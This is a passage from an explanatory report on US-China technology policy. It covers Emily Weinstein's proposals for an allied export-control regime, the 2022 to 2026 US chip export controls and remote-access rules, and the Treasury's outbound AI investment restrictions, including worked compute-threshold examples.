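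The bigger problem was that the regimes exist to stop the spread of weapons, and Wassenaar's founding document rules out targeting any state or group of states. They offer no basis for controlling a commercial technology on the grounds that China might dominate it, that the police use it to repress people, or that military-civil fusion could carry it into the army. Many allied governments had built their own laws around the regimes' lists. Except in cases of weapons proliferation or arms embargoes, they could not block a sale of unlisted goods on the basis of who was buying. This gap is serious when a Chinese defence company wants to buy ordinary computer chips.

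For years, allies had told Washington that their laws did not allow stricter export controls. Then in early 2022 they imposed them on Russia. Wolf and Weinstein wanted to build on the allies' new willingness before it faded.

Wolf and Weinstein proposed that the allies start with a common document listing what they had already agreed to do about Russia. A charter would follow, and then one new control to show that the body worked. The most likely candidate was a shared rule on sales of unlisted goods to military users in countries under arms embargoes, including China. Members would judge later proposals by whether the control served an old purpose that Russia or China was blocking, or a new one that the four regimes could not address. Wolf and Weinstein thought that trying to do everything at once would probably fail. They conceded that it would be hard to distinguish security controls from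 protectionism, but thought a clear mandate would make it possible.

In return, members could trade controlled goods with one another more easily and would be exempt from most American extraterritorial rules. They would have to pass laws allowing controls on particular countries and users, and hire many more technical experts.

The founding members would be what Weinstein called "techno-democracies", democratic countries that produce advanced technology, with others joining later. She insisted on including Taiwan, partly on moral grounds and partly because it is home to TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, which made it essential to any discussion of semiconductor supply chains. She didn't discuss what Beijing might do to the other members. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name, China recalled its ambassador, imposed a trade embargo and put pressure on European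 firms that bought Lithuanian goods, according to *Taiwan* (2022), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report for that year. A formal export control regime with Taiwan as a member would probably provoke China more.

Weinstein called creating the regime "relatively simple" because Congress would not have to pass a new law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the administration take any action necessary to carry out the act's aims. But allies without the powers they need would have to change their own laws, and she acknowledged that getting them to do so was the harder part.

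Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Estevez both backed a new export control regime and said they were working on one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New Export Control Regime Could Reduce Trade Tensions, Counter China, Professor Says* (2022). Wolf was still arguing for one before the Senate Banking Committee in February 2023, in testimony excerpted as *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*.

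### Finding the chokepoints

In her other two recommendations, Weinstein built on her 2021 requests for a supply-chain audit office and a public store of Chinese-language material.

She now wanted a task force on supply chain chokepoints. Much of the information exists, she said, but it is behind paywalls, inside companies that don't want competitors to see it, or in researchers' heads. The task force would collect it and remove identifying details before giving it to the government. It would study where China depended on others, as Murphy had done, and also where the United States and its partners depended on China, for instance for lithium and pharmaceuticals.

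Commissioner Michael Wessel thought this would lead to more delay. He said the government already had "a pretty good idea" of where China had leverage over it, and had delayed when it should have acted. Commissioner Derek Scissors disagreed, saying that nobody knew enough about the materials and components inside finished goods. His point matters a good deal for chips, because a country can buy all its chips from friendly countries and still depend on a rival for the materials that go into them.

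Weinstein's last proposal was a centre that would follow science and technology around the world using unclassified sources. She wanted Congress to fund it steadily and keep it outside the intelligence agencies, so that companies and universities could use its work. Allies could contribute too, so the US government might hear sooner if, for example, German researchers made an advance in hypersonics. She also hoped the centre would help with "emerging and foundational technologies", a category that Congress had told the Commerce Department in 2018 to identify and control. Scissors said the department had mocked the idea of foundational technologies for four years and then dropped the term.

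### Would a regime built for Russia work on China?

According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript, Weinstein wanted to codify what the allies had done to Russia, but she also said that China was very different from Russia. Scissors objected that the result would be "useless against the Chinese" and asked what she would do if a proper regime aimed at China never came about.

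She answered with a smaller plan. Allies could align their rules on military buyers without forming a regime, and start by blocking sales to China's ten or so largest state-owned defence companies. This was useful but did not address the contradiction. Her written proposal contained a fuller answer, which was for members to select new items and users for new purposes. She mainly wanted to keep the legal powers and working relationships from the Russian case.

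Allies might still not use those powers. Weinstein's testimony said they were unlikely to treat China as they had treated Russia unless it invaded Taiwan. Estevez had told Congress that he could not have got the same response from allies before Russia invaded Ukraine. Weinstein took this as an argument for setting up channels early, but it could equally suggest that the allies had lacked the will to act, which a new organisation would not supply.

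Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked whether the regime was meant for a crisis or for peacetime, since supply chain and human rights concerns could not wait for a war. Weinstein said both. Wessel agreed with the aim of allied coordination but worried that the United States was strengthening China "while we wait for Godot", and complained that Washington applied the foreign direct product rule inconsistently. Weinstein replied that the rule was sometimes appropriate, but that allies cooperate more readily when they have a say. She admitted that some would do nothing unless Washington forced them.

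Weinstein was least convincing when Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler asked what would happen to trade if China and the United States went to war over Taiwan. She doubted that the two economies could ever separate completely, because goods would still flow through third countries. Fiedler asked whether NATO allies would keep trading with a country that was fighting the United States, and she said she had no good answer. Bonnie Glaser, another panelist, thought trade would nearly stop.

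AI hardware came up only indirectly, when Commissioner Carolyn Bartholomew asked how Washington should respond if Chinese equipment turned up with Russian forces in Ukraine. Weinstein said she would support controls on a large arms maker such as Norinco if investigators could show that it had supplied the equipment directly. But she said controls on parts that anyone can buy would probably do more harm than good. After reports of Nvidia chips in Russian military equipment, she had looked on Chinese shopping sites and found one of the company's graphics cards for sale. Her argument is strong for consumer graphics cards but weaker for the expensive processors that AI developers buy by the thousand, because there are fewer sellers and buyers to watch.

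### What the Commission took up

The Commission's annual report of November 2022 made 39 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. None of the ten called for a new export control regime or an open-source analysis centre.

The closest match to Weinstein's advice was a Supply Chain Mapping Unit, inside a new government office, that would continuously track the most critical supply chains, including semiconductors. But the unit would look for American dependence on Chinese suppliers. Weinstein had also wanted to know where China was vulnerable, because officials need that information to decide what to control.

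Fishman had more success with his proposal for a permanent interagency committee that would plan economic measures before a crisis, as the Pentagon plans for wars. The Commission recommended a nearly identical committee. It said the committee should plan for scenarios including a Chinese attack on Taiwan or a blockade, and should try to make joint plans with other governments. This would give Washington some of the early coordination that Weinstein wanted, without a new regime or a seat for Taiwan.

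The Commission also took up Wessel's complaint about enforcement in its report. It asked for reports every six months on how the Commerce Department was enforcing the foreign direct product rules and which licences it had approved for China. It also wanted American companies to disclose each year their investments in firms linked to China's military, a subject Weinstein had left out of her recommendations this time. The Commission's report was current to 7 October 2022, the day BIS released its new chip controls on China.

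## US chip controls and outbound investment rules since the testimony

On 7 October 2022, BIS released chip controls that applied to all of China. The United States imposed them alone, although Weinstein had told the Commission earlier that year that export controls work best when allies impose them together. It then spent much of 2023 persuading Japan and the Netherlands to join. The United States moved more slowly on outbound investment and, at first, more narrowly, which was closer to her advice.

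### The October 2022 controls

The rule covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.

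Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its link runs at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then legally offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculates just as fast but has a 400-gigabyte link, and later the H800, a similarly modified version of its newer H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, but Chinese companies had already bought large numbers of A800s and H800s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model that made it known abroad.

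The rule was stricter on factories. American toolmakers needed a licence to supply any Chinese plant making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past comparable limits. US citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a plant, even with foreign equipment. Within days, American suppliers had pulled engineers out of some Chinese factories.

### How the allies joined

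Despite these measures, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell most of their machines to China. The Dutch government had withheld an export licence for ASML's most advanced lithography machines since 2019, but ASML could still sell the previous generation, which SMIC could use to make 7-nanometre chips. Japan began controlling exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for the better machines in ASML's previous generation.

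The allies' response to the chip controls counts against a strict reading of Weinstein's satellite example, in which foreign suppliers took the business that Americans gave up. The governments of the main foreign suppliers joined within a year of the unilateral American move. Weinstein had conceded in questioning that some allies would do nothing unless Washington forced them. But the delay let machines reach China before the allies' rules could stop them. In the third quarter of 2023, China accounted for 46 percent of ASML's machine sales, about twice its share in the previous quarter. ASML said it was filling old orders, mostly for less advanced chips.

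In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that BIS trusted to run their own controls. Wolf and Weinstein had proposed the same approach in 2022, exempting countries that adopt matching controls from most American extraterritorial rules.

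On the public record, the allies have not created a fifth export control regime and instead coordinate through separate national rules and private negotiation. Congress has not set up the open-source analysis centre Weinstein wanted either. The Commerce Department opened a Supply Chain Center in 2023, but it mainly studies where American industry is exposed. The chokepoints task force Weinstein proposed would also have studied where China is exposed.

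### What China can buy now

The Biden administration's last attempt at a general system was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms depending on the country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In early December 2026 the position for Chinese buyers was as follows:

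- BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.
- It reviews applications to send Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China case by case.
- It presumes refusal if a Chinese-owned company wants any of these chips for use outside China.
- Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

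The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, sets the H200 policy. A chip qualifies if its processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a score of about 20,900.

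Most of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order or divert factory capacity from US buyers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers, so a company that sells more at home may apply to send more to China. The Chinese recipient must also screen remote users, and an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

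Few chips had shipped by the summer, in large part because Beijing required its own import licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Meanwhile, Kessler was pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

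### Renting chips abroad

The November rule addresses the cloud-computing gap that Weinstein worked on after her testimony. Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

The rule's threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million at one data centre or a linked group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would score about 32 million, so the rule would cover a rented cluster the size of the one that trained V3, but not smaller customers. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule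 also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the Biden framework.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, with writing the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted the rule to the end.

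In 2021 Weinstein told the commissioners that an administration must choose its goal before its policy. The administration doesn't seem to have done that before writing the 2026 rules. In January it allowed licensed sales of chips it had previously blocked, and in November it closed off one way of renting the same chips. The public fight between Treasury and Commerce suggests that the two departments wanted different things, although the two decisions could be consistent, since Washington at least learns who has the chips when it licenses a sale.

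### Delay and substitution

Weinstein expected controls to delay China and to push it towards making its own technology. Both have happened, though it is harder to say how much the controls contributed.

The best evidence that the controls delayed China is in manufacturing. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, while SMIC was still refining its 7-nanometre process. That gap is close to the "generations behind" that Weinstein named as the aim. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a small number compared with Nvidia's output. Chinese companies also worked hard to get American chips. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia processors, on the same day that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales. Companies with good enough chips at home would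 have had little reason to smuggle, or to rent from Megaspeed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The argument that the controls backfired is based on what happened when Washington relaxed them. In 2022 Chinese companies would have bought a chip like the H200 in bulk. By 2026 Beijing was rationing imports, and James described home-made chips as having cornered the Chinese market. American restrictions had given Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy elsewhere and a political argument for keeping foreign rivals out. Nvidia lost sales that would have paid for research. If Chinese chips eventually match American ones, the controls will have given the United States a few years' lead but created a permanent competitor.

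However, market share is weak evidence for that second account. When one government restricts exports and the other restricts imports, domestic chips will lead the market regardless of their quality. China's push for self-sufficiency also predates the controls, as Weinstein showed. The AI boom would have drawn money into Chinese chip design anyway.

Leaks make the effect still harder to measure. Besides the H800s, the smuggling and the rented data centres, TSMC made chips for the Chinese design firm Sophgo that matched one inside Huawei's AI processor. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Supporters of controls can therefore blame any Chinese success on poor enforcement, while critics can attribute it to the controls themselves, and neither side can observe how China would have done without them.

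The Dutch restriction on ASML's most advanced machines has probably had the clearest effect, because no other company sells them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of such a machine but had not yet made working chips with it. This supports Weinstein's view that allies matter most where they control the chokepoint, but it also shows that China is working to replace even the equipment that is hardest to replace.

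### Counting American money in Chinese AI

If chips were scarce and money was not, restricting American investment should matter less. Weinstein studied this question after her second testimony, publishing an analysis with her CSET colleague Ngor Luong in February 2023. They used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, to examine deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021.

They found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, 17 percent of the 2,299 deals they identified. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, 37 percent of everything Chinese AI companies raised in the period. That total includes money from all investors, so if an American fund contributes $1 million to a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. Crunchbase does not list the American share, so the $40.2 billion is an upper limit on what Americans invested in these deals.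 The database also omits undisclosed deals.

*A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that 243 American investors funded 474 Chinese AI companies "with $40.29 billion" between 2015 and 2023. If that total also covers whole funding rounds, as its closeness to the CSET figure suggests, it wrongly attributes other investors' money to Americans.

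Ninety-one percent of the American deals came at venture capital stages, where investors are most likely to provide the advice and contacts that Zachary Arnold described to the Commission in 2021.

Weinstein and Luong asked the government to define its objective and run a pilot programme to collect data, consistent with Weinstein's earlier preference for knowing more before restricting anything. They also went further than Weinstein had in 2021, calling for a way to stop Americans investing in companies on the Entity List and for the Treasury to add private firms to its list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

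### The investment rule in force

President Biden signed an executive order on outbound investment in August 2023, covering semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some deals and requires investors to report others, according to the department's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)*. For AI, the restriction often depends on the computing power used to train a system. Americans may not invest in the developer of a system trained with more than 10^25 operations, and they must notify the Treasury if they invest in the developer of one trained with between 10^23 and 10^25.

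Suppose a Californian venture fund pays $20 million for new shares in a private AI company in Hangzhou, which is training a model with 300 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six. Here the total is 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which makes the deal illegal. The Treasury could force the fund to sell and fine it up to $40 million, twice the value of the deal.

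If the model instead has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10^24 operations, so the fund may invest but must file a notification within 30 days after closing. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, the deal is banned regardless of the model's size if the company intends the system for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance.

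By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, because only 37 billion of its parameters are active for each token. Based on that model alone, an American fund could legally have invested in the company if it filed the form. But a Chinese hedge fund had financed DeepSeek, which lends some support to Arnold's view that such companies can do without American capital.

The rule also exempts publicly traded shares and many small passive stakes in funds. The Treasury does not review deals in advance or publish a list of covered companies. Investors must decide for themselves whether a deal is covered after "a reasonable and diligent inquiry", and may be liable if they miss facts that such an inquiry would have revealed. Weinstein's proposed public repository of Chinese-language material would help, since a fund that cannot read a start-up's Chinese website may not find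 out that it sells to the police.

Narrow rules make sense if American investors contribute mainly expertise rather than cash. They cost less to comply with and leave ordinary investment alone. The argument against them is that a determined investor can stay just below a threshold, and that a threshold set in 2024 soon stops identifying the AI models that matter.

### From thresholds to a ban

Congress made the programme permanent in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 18 December 2025. The law added supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and extended the rules to countries including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed regulations to implement the law.

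The proposal would drop the computing thresholds and ban investment in covered companies that develop any AI system, which it calls a "super intelligence system". Both deals in the example above would become illegal. So would an investment in a Chinese maker of robots or self-driving cars, because the definition covers anything that runs on a model, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. Rhodium's analysts think the Treasury gave up on thresholds because AI was advancing too fast for any single measure to identify the advanced models.

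If a target is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, the proposal would also ban any deal that an investor would otherwise only have to report, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The current rule already does this for companies on the Entity List, which was one of Weinstein and Luong's recommendations. Stock purchases and investments of $50,000 or less would stay exempt, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

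A flat ban is simpler to enforce, but it would give the government less information. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). These filings were the nearest thing to the data collection that Weinstein and Luong had asked for, and most of those covering AI would stop under a ban. The ban would also be largely unilateral, so European and Gulf investors could still buy the stakes that Americans gave up. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules. Public comments close on 7 December 2026, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The computing thresholds apply until the new rule takes effect.
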